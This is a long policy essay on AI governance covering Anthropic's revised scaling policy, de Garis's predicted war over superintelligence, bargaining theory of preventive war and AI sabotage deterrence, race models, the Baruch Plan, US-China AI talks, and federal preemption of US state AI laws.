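Anthropic made the industry's best-known if-then commitment in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, when it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their capabilities. The company called the policy an early iteration and said it would almost certainly have to change course. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

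The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that its tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company could hardly meet the old policy's strictest requirements alone.

These reasons have some merit. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, also doubt that one developer's pause would achieve much. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, so competition was no surprise in 2026. Outsiders who relied on the promise now know that the company can withdraw such a promise as the danger approaches. Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts this kind of reversal, because a company gives up nothing by promising to pause while the trigger is far away, but has billions of dollars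 and its position in the industry at stake when the trigger is close.

Karnofsky argues for frequent revision, which makes the problem harder because a company that can correct a bad threshold can also delete a good one. One remedy would be a law that lets a regulator update the tests and thresholds fairly easily but requires a new statute to remove the duty to respond. Because the law would apply to every American developer, it would meet Anthropic's objection within the United States. Amodei seems to accept much of this reasoning, since he now argues that even one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments can endanger the public.

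The objection would also apply between countries. An American law requiring a pause might come under the same pressure if a Chinese company were a few months behind, and Congress can repeal its own laws, as it did with Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. Winter and Bullock hope that sharing information with close allies will make later cooperation easier, but a trigger would bind China too only if someone negotiated it with Beijing.

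### Capacity without a path

Winter and Bullock's programme could count as a decision or as indecision, depending on whether it includes a trigger, a condition that would require the government to choose. A government that hires experts, collects reports and tests models is better able to choose, but it may never have to. Winter and Bullock mention if-then commitments as one promising kind of flexible rule, but they do not name a trigger of their own and expect the appropriate authorities to decide when action is needed. The Advisory Committee on Uranium also had expert advice but no trigger.

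The programme also leaves one path in place while governments prepare, in which companies compete under light rules, build data centres and automate their research. Winter and Bullock openly prefer this to early restrictions, and they think a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They say people who disagree should support their measures anyway while campaigning for stronger ones. Advocates of a halt can reasonably accept the measures on those terms, since inspectors and whistleblowers would be useful to them too, but they cannot accept the advice to avoid strict rules in the meantime, because they think the danger arises during that period.

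To turn the programme into a real decision about procedure, a government would only have to name the findings that require a response, give some body the authority to order that response, and set a date by which the legislature must vote on a path even if none of those findings has appeared. Each of these steps would weaken the broad agreement that makes the programme attractive. Almost everyone can support better tests, but a threshold low enough to give warning in time will divide the people who want to slow down from those who do not.

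## Whether an open choice leads to conflict between states or camps

A government that has named its triggers and set a date still hasn't chosen a path until a trigger occurs or the date arrives. Some people think this interval is dangerous. They fear that supporters and opponents of advanced AI will fight each other, or that one state will attack a rival before the rival's AI becomes too strong.

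### De Garis's war over superintelligence

The most extreme prediction is in Hugo de Garis's *The Artilect War* (2008). De Garis was then directing a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China. He predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than people, and that the dispute would end in a war that killed billions.

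Hugo de Garis expects people to split into three camps over artilects, machines far more intelligent than humans. Cosmists want to build them, partly from curiosity and partly from an almost religious feeling that humanity exists to create a higher form of life. Terrans want to stop them, because artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains.

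De Garis thinks Terrans and Cosmists cannot live side by side, as people with incompatible ideals often can, because an artilect that turned on its makers could kill everyone else too. Terrans therefore can't let Cosmists take the risk on their own. Some Cyborgs argue that if everyone became a Cyborg, nobody would be left to fight about artilects. But an advanced Cyborg looks much like an artilect to a Terran, so the spread of Cyborgs would add to Terrans' alarm. De Garis also doubts that anyone could persuade the Cosmists to give up, because by then artificial brains would be the world's largest industry, and the American and Chinese armed forces would each be afraid of falling behind.

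He describes the way to war roughly as follows:

1. Household robots and similar products become more intelligent every year.
2. As they approach human intelligence, people argue about whether to set a limit, and political parties form around the three positions.
3. Alarm turns to panic. Assassins kill the heads of AI companies, and arsonists burn robot factories.
4. The Terrans decide they must strike before artilects and Cyborgs become too powerful to defeat. They seize the world government that de Garis expects by mid-century and begin killing their opponents.
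5. The Cosmists, who have read the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves, fight back.

De Garis gets his death toll by extending the trend in deaths from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million) through World War I (20 million) to World War II (50–100 million). Three wars are a poor basis for a forecast, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the trend would predict. But his argument would be alarming even with a much smaller death toll.

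### From a divided public to organised killing

De Garis's argument is weakest where it moves from political parties to organised violence. As evidence that the dispute will be bitter, he reports that his audiences split roughly evenly when he asks them to vote on building artilects. But he also says that most of these people are highly ambivalent, as he is. People who half agree with the other side seem more likely to accept a compromise or a delay than to start killing.

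The camps have also not formed as he expected. Many of the people who build frontier models share the Terrans' fear, including the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to ban superintelligence, reposted his essay as another warning legislators should heed. Political opponents have so far fought mainly through institutions, as in the dispute between the federal government and the states over AI laws.

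In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. These incidents resemble de Garis's third step on a very small scale. A closer comparison is Ted Kaczynski, who killed three Americans with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995 in a personal campaign against industrial technology. He terrified people but did not start a movement that could fight a war. Mass unemployment or a disaster caused by AI might make violence more common, but de Garis's war would require armed factions that the police and the army could no longer control.

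Whether an early decision would prevent the war de Garis describes depends on what people decide. A well-enforced ban would remove the Terrans' reason to strike, and it would be easiest to impose before the Cosmists had a huge industry and weapons of their own. A firm decision to build artilects would probably make the Terrans attack sooner, because they would lose hope of winning peacefully. An open choice lets both camps keep that hope, but in de Garis's story the machines improve every year regardless, and the Terrans attack because they are running out of time. That motive is more plausible among states, which already have armies and have no police force above them.

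### Why a state may fight before it weakens

The American political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys lives and wealth, two states would both gain if they could agree, without fighting, on a settlement that reflected their chances of winning. He gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such a settlement. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to bluff about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement that both would prefer to war.

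A dispute over whether to build superintelligence concerns something indivisible, because nobody can build half of one. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisibility does not by itself explain war. The two sides could draw lots, with odds that matched their chances of winning a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, so what might seem to be a third problem is also a problem of commitment.

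States find it hardest to make credible commitments when power is shifting between them. A declining state may attack now because its rival cannot bind itself to show restraint later. According to Fearon, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if it never expects the rival to attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise moderation in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but he does not think it caused the war by itself.

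A small example shows how large the shift has to be. Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner keeps the whole prize in both, and each side pays 0.1 for the war. A would win today with probability 0.8, so fighting now is worth

$$0.8 \times 2 - 0.1 = 1.5$$

to A. Now suppose that A's chance of winning will fall by 0.5, to 0.3. In the second period B could get $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$ by fighting, so it will not accept less than 0.6 in a settlement, and A can expect at most 0.4. Even if B lets A have the whole prize in the first period, peace is worth at most $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$ to A, which is less than 1.5. A therefore attacks.

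Both states would do better than in a war if B could make a binding promise to leave A 0.6 in the second period. A would get 1.6 and B would get 0.4, while war today is worth only 0.3 to B. But A knows that B will be strong enough by then to break the promise.

If A's chance will fall by only 0.3, to 0.5, B can get no more than 0.4 by fighting later. B can then credibly leave A as much as 0.6, peace is worth up to 1.6 to A, and the two states can avoid war. Much still depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's own model the rising state does so, and it leaves the other only what the other could get by fighting. A would then prefer war in both cases:

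| Fall in A's chance of winning | Value to A of fighting now | Value to A of peace on the best credible terms | Value to A of peace if B sets the later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Powell gives a general condition for cases in which no terms will work. Let $M_A$ and $M_B$ be what each state can secure by fighting, in the first or the second period. With a total prize of 2 and no discounting of the future, bargaining is certain to fail if

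$$M_B(2) - M_B(1) > 2 - \left[M_A(1) + M_B(1)\right].$$

The left side is the growth in B's power, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting now. In the example, they save $2 - (1.5 + 0.3) = 0.2$. B's power grows by more than this (0.3) when A's chance falls by 0.5, but by less (0.1) when A's chance falls by 0.3.

Whether a state has chosen a path for AI is not part of the condition. On this theory, an open choice is harmless while the balance of power stays roughly stable, but dangerous if AI changes the balance quickly and neither side can bind itself. An early agreement to slow down would help by making the shift smaller, while an early decision to race would make it larger. Fearon adds that a rising state can have good reason to give up some of its new strength, because it may then avoid an attack. The AI Futures Project's proposal to put data centres within the rival's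 reach is based on the same reasoning.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that superintelligence would cause a shift too large for any great power to tolerate. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the AI company Scale at the time. If a rival built a superintelligence and lost control of it, everyone's survival would be at risk. If the rival kept control, it could dominate everyone else. The three therefore expect states to disable dangerous projects before they are finished, through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing data centres.

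They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If each government knows that the other would wreck its attempt to build a superintelligence, neither should try. They use this argument against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which they think would typically lead to extreme escalation. In their view, Aschenbrenner's state-led project could start the conflict that he wants the United States to win.

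States lose less from sabotage than from war, which can make a settlement harder to reach. In the example above, a fall of more than 0.4 in A's chance of winning rules out a settlement. If each side lost only 0.02 from fighting, rather than 0.1, a fall of more than 0.24 would be enough, because the two states would save less by keeping the peace. MAIM might therefore lead to frequent small attacks that could grow into larger ones, unless the threat of sabotage were so convincing that nobody had to carry it out.

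According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a regime based on sabotage is stable only if both sides can see enough of what the other is building and have enough ability to sabotage it. The paper's historical examples are Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None was a peacetime attack by one great power on another, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. AI projects may be harder to watch than nuclear ones, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model.

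Uncertainty about a rival's project can be worse than knowledge of it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, introduces a paper by the political scientists Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a rival can deter if it sees them in time. When a government can hide such an investment, it may be tempted to present the result as a fait accompli, and its rival may attack on suspicion alone. Their example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

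The regime might also fail just as AI became more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security and AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage impossible. Governments could then stop a rival's project only by threatening it with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Aschenbrenner's advice to protect the laboratories at once would make theft and sabotage harder, but it would also leave a frightened rival with fewer choices between doing nothing and bombing.

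An advantage in striking first would further raise the risk of conflict. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would rather both live than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In Powell's model, if war destroys a fifth of what the states are fighting over, no settlement is secure once attacking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Cyberattacks may give such an advantage, because an attacker can use an unknown flaw only until the defender finds and repairs it.

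The risk of conflict depends on how fast AI will change the balance of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, the balance will not shift enough in any single year to justify an attack. Nuclear weapons should also restrain governments, because a country that can destroy its attacker has less to fear from falling behind. This would not hold if superintelligence could disarm that country. But leaders act on what they believe, and some already speak as if the winner will take everything. In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

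### Races without a war

Rivals who never attack each other can still cause a disaster by neglecting safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who then worked on future risks at Oxford, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for ability minus safety wins.

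The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity, $e$, which is 0 if a team is equally happy for a rival to win safely and 1 if it regards a rival's victory as being as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's ability and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, the leader can afford a safety level of at most

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to the maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead among bitter enemies chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, it can double its safety level to 0.4. Additional teams can increase the danger as well. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information also increases it, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. MAIM needs rivals to watch each other closely, so the same openness that deters a secret project could make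 an open race less safe.

These results seem to favour an early decision, before more teams join and rivals grow more hostile. But Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found in *To regulate or not* that whether regulation helps depends on the kind of race. They simulated developers who either take precautions, which require money and time, or ignore them and work $s$ times as fast. Others take precautions at first and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. With probability $p_r$, a developer who ignores precautions loses everything it has gained. Over time, developers tend to imitate whichever behaviour has the highest payoff.

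In a short race, where the final prize matters much more than any earlier income, they found that:

- If $p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}$, carelessness is so risky that developers avoid it anyway, and regulation changes nothing.
- If $p_r$ lies between $1 - \frac{1}{s}$ and $1 - \frac{1}{3s}$, all would be better off taking precautions, but careless developers win the race and others copy them. Regulation helps.
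- If $p_r < 1 - \frac{1}{s}$, the gain from speed is worth the risk even when everyone takes it, and regulation does harm.

If careless developers work 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, regulation is useful only when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. In a long race, careful developers generally do better because steady earnings matter more than the final prize. Under some conditions, the regulator in such a race should encourage risk-taking.

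This is an argument for learning how long the race will be and how risky it is before imposing a rule, but it is weaker for the largest dangers. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, so a gamble can score well in the model even if its worst results fall on people outside the race. They report that their findings also hold when a disaster hurts all the racers, but that still excludes everyone else. Developers in the model also learn by imitating those who did well, which would be little use after an accident that killed everyone.

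### The Baruch Plan

Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed a firm decision on how to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946 its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, called for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

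The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then discuss how to enforce the ban. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

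Each government was asking the other to give up its protection first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and abandon its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm relying on a promise about inspections. Bad faith may also explain the failure. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and some American officials thought the clause on the veto guaranteed a Soviet refusal. In either case, making the proposal early did not solve the problem of commitment.

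But the failure did not lead to war, even though the United States, much like state A, had a monopoly and expected to lose it. Some Americans wanted war. In 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the idea. Bargaining theory can explain this restraint. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, so the shift looked slow. War also looked very dangerous, because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The case is therefore only partly reassuring about AI, where leaders may expect a faster shift and see little danger in sabotage.

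### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. The two governments discussed AI again during trade talks in September 2026, in what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes as the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. A few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two governments' statements, printed together in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

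Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said beforehand that the two sides would advance their dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, spread good methods of testing advanced models, and let each side warn the other directly about serious incidents. After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement included this agreement. The Chinese account was vaguer, with Xinhua saying that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*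 (2026).

An incident channel could prevent an accidental war. If a large data centre failed suddenly, its government might suspect sabotage, and a quick message from the other side could help, especially if both had agreed in advance what evidence to share. But talk alone is often unreliable. Fearon showed that when a state loses nothing by making a statement, it will say whatever gets it the best terms, and its rival will learn nothing. The channel should therefore work best for accidents that both sides want to contain, and worst for finding out whether either side is secretly close to building a superintelligence.

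Neither government has promised to limit what it develops, so the commitment problem remains. Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. Three days before his meeting with Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved after the meeting, and that the two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

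China also reacted badly to Amodei's first call for pacing, in September. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", and Beijing compared the proposal to a Cold War tactic, according to TechRadar. Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he presented restraint partly as a way to keep China behind. Guo may have objected more to this than to slower development.

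### If the United States slowed down alone

Many people who oppose a slowdown assume that China would continue at the same speed and overtake the United States. In December 2026, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, tested this assumption. Judged by release dates, Chinese models are about six to seven months behind the best American ones. The true gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often hold back their strongest models for a while.

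Like Lifland and colleagues, ChinaTalk thinks part of China's progress depends on the leading American companies. It calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Chinese laboratories can train on American models' outputs, adopt efficiency gains that others have already proved, and buy training data that has become much cheaper. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, according to one estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute thinks training on American outputs closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that without any drafting China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

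ChinaTalk then considers two policies. If the US government restricted companies' computing power or their use of AI in research, the United States would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it, partly because each further advance needs several times as much computing power and China is short of chips. If American companies instead held back finished models for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk doesn't count this delay as pacing, because American capabilities would keep growing at the same rate. Scher and colleagues' estimate that China would catch up in about six months applies to a complete halt, which neither policy is. Even after a halt, catching up would probably take longer than that if ChinaTalk is right that Chinese companies advance partly by learning from American models.

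These estimates are uncertain, and one of their main inputs may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data others extract from its models by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind at first, but its progress will depend less on American models, so an American slowdown will slow China less.

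If ChinaTalk is roughly right, the United States could start slowing down without first solving the commitment problem that defeated Baruch's proposal. Beijing would also have less reason to fear a sudden American breakthrough. But the American lead rests largely on computing power, and Washington protects that lead by denying China advanced chips. That policy would make a slowdown safer for the United States, but it is also one of the main sources of friction with China.

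## Whether one decision is better than many

Whether the United States could slow AI down on its own also depends on who can decide for the whole country. Congress, the president, the courts and fifty state legislatures all have some say over the same models. Policy becomes fragmented when they make separate and possibly incompatible choices.

Fragmentation and delay are separate problems, though people often treat them as one. Many authorities can act promptly, as American states did when they enacted more than a hundred AI laws in 2025. A single agreement can also be slow. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, and another eight to bring it into force, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) recount in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* Someone can therefore want early decisions about AI without wanting one authority to make them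 all.

Delay in Congress tends to cause fragmentation because states pass their own laws in the meantime. Each new law gains supporters who would resist preemption, the displacement of state law by a national law on the same matter. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption."

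### One international body or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked at how centralisation had worked in other fields, mainly trade and the environment. They call governance centralised when one umbrella body has authority over an issue, and they treat centralisation as a matter of degree.

A single body can have more political weight. The World Trade Organization's rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Without a central authority, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and its parties took nearly three decades to agree to cut those too. A single body is also cheaper to take part in. When there are many organisations, poorer countries and civil society groups can't send people to every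 meeting, and the organisations have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

But large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to produce a 38% cut among 125 parties. A central institution may also be unable to adapt to problems outside its original mission. Lobbyists need to win over only one organisation, although having many favours whoever can afford to lobby them all. If a flagship AI body failed in public, governments might be reluctant to try again, and if it survived without achieving anything, it might block better efforts.

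Strict rules also discourage countries from joining. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement included few legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval. This problem may be milder for frontier AI than for climate, because a strict agreement between the United States and China would already cover most frontier developers. But Cihon and colleagues warn that the leading AI powers may be the countries most averse to global regulation.

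Forum shopping, or choosing whichever institution suits one's aims, can help or harm. Developed countries moved intellectual property in trade out of a UN body where developing countries wanted to address it, and eventually into the WTO. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums, and they got a treaty banning landmines. Powerful states are usually the most successful at forum shopping, so many separate AI bodies would probably give the United States and China more room to avoid unwelcome rules than their critics.

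Separate bodies sometimes coordinate without anyone in charge. Many trade agreements gradually merged into the WTO, but this took decades. If Kokotajlo is right that companies will automate AI research around 2028, AI institutions won't have decades to coordinate.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralisation. A well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, whether they cooperate, and whether anyone fills the gaps. Six years later, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a later book by Maas, describes the international response as fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". Governments have avoided locking in a bad central body, but the existing bodies have not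 formed a system that can restrain a developer.

### How many state laws there are

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in American states in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Other counts can differ from this one without being wrong. Researchers must decide whether a budget bill that mentions AI once is an AI bill, whether identical bills in a state's two chambers count once or twice, and whether to include resolutions and study commissions. The cut-off date also matters, since a governor may sign or veto a bill months after the legislature passes it.

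A total also gives the same weight to a law on deepfakes and a law on frontier models, and few laws govern how frontier models are made. When Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, listed examples of the laws she meant her federal bill to displace, she named only three: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Most state AI laws concern how people use AI and would remain much the same whichever path the country chose for frontier development.

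### Executive Order 14365 and the lawsuits

On 11 December 2025, months after the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and refer suitable ones to the task force. States with such laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money.

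The order does not itself cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to do so. Federal officials can ask a court to rule that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but Congress has passed no general AI statute for state laws to conflict with.

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* reports that by the spring the Commerce Department's review had stalled, along with related work at two other agencies. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are invalid where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

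The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's act. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled, Broadband Breakfast reported, so the suits did not settle how much federal officials can do without a new statute.

The White House has also used political pressure. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". No one opposed the bill in a House committee, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

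### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Only Congress can settle the matter by statute. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which included a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

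- disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risks and what their tests show;
- audits and independent verification of that work;
- reports to governments about safety and security incidents.

States could still apply general laws to AI companies, regulate those who use or deploy AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

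Section 9 has no expiry date and would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. For at least some months, states could not enforce their own rules and parts of the federal replacement would not yet apply. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) adds that the market for independent verifiers would take years to build.

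The bill shows how a central rule can fail when circumstances change. Its federal duties apply only to models trained using more than 10^26 operations, and the responsible official may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, as Scher and colleagues expect, the federal duties won't apply to some of them. States might be unable to cover those models, at least for incident reports, because section 9 defines a developer as almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model.

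Power would also become more concentrated within the federal government. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. This power would allow a fast response, but if the secretary hesitated, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict the model on that ground.

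Enforcement would be less centralised. State attorneys general could request companies' reports and sue over violations, though a federal suit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. Trahan's office (2026) defended a similar arrangement in the June draft as a way to have one standard without making the federal government "a single point of failure". This arrangement helps if the federal government fails to enforce the standard, but not if the standard is too weak.

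On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would turn section 9(b) into "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override only weaker state laws. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

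A federal floor would let California or New York tighten its rules if the federal ones proved too lax, but people would disagree about which laws are more protective. Suppose federal law required reports on all serious incidents within 15 days, and a state required reports within 24 hours but only if someone had died. The state law would set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents, and a court would probably have to decide whether federal law preempted it.

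The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities will be too small to override a veto, and the president, who wants to preempt state laws, may well refuse to sign a bill that protects the strictest of them.

### Industry's case for one standard

Reyner (2026) reported in *White House Pushes Congress to Override State AI Laws* that the White House believes individual states should not regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and is tied to national security and foreign policy. Adam Thierer's testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and federal preemption in aviation as precedents for a national approach.

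Companies also complain that some legal duties conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said at a panel in December 2026 that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also warned that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

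Companies facing different rules can often follow the strictest one everywhere, unless the rules contradict each other. Schruers's example comes close to a contradiction, but it concerns consumer services, and section 9(b) would leave most rules on the use of AI to the states. The bill's costlier duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, which can afford to file several similar reports. Industry's best argument for a single standard therefore supports much broader preemption than the bill contains.

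In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which assumes that without state laws businesses would adopt AI faster, that AI would make them more productive, and that the government would tax the additional output. If state laws hardly slow adoption, the government would not get most of the $600 billion.

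Broadband Breakfast noted that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably question the adoption assumption, since they think adoption is slow mainly because organisations need time to change and because unsafe tools fail. The estimate is also for preempting state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of the value of section 9(b). And the gain to the federal budget doesn't measure the gain to society as a whole, because it leaves out the harm that the state laws would have prevented.

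### The states' case for variety

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not acted and that states can test different approaches in the meantime. Fiefia and Butler both describe states with the old phrase "laboratories of democracy". In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), Butler wrote that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. He accepts that federal law can bring consistency, but he wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

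In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. The signatories included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They feared that companies would use the freeze in court to challenge many other state laws.

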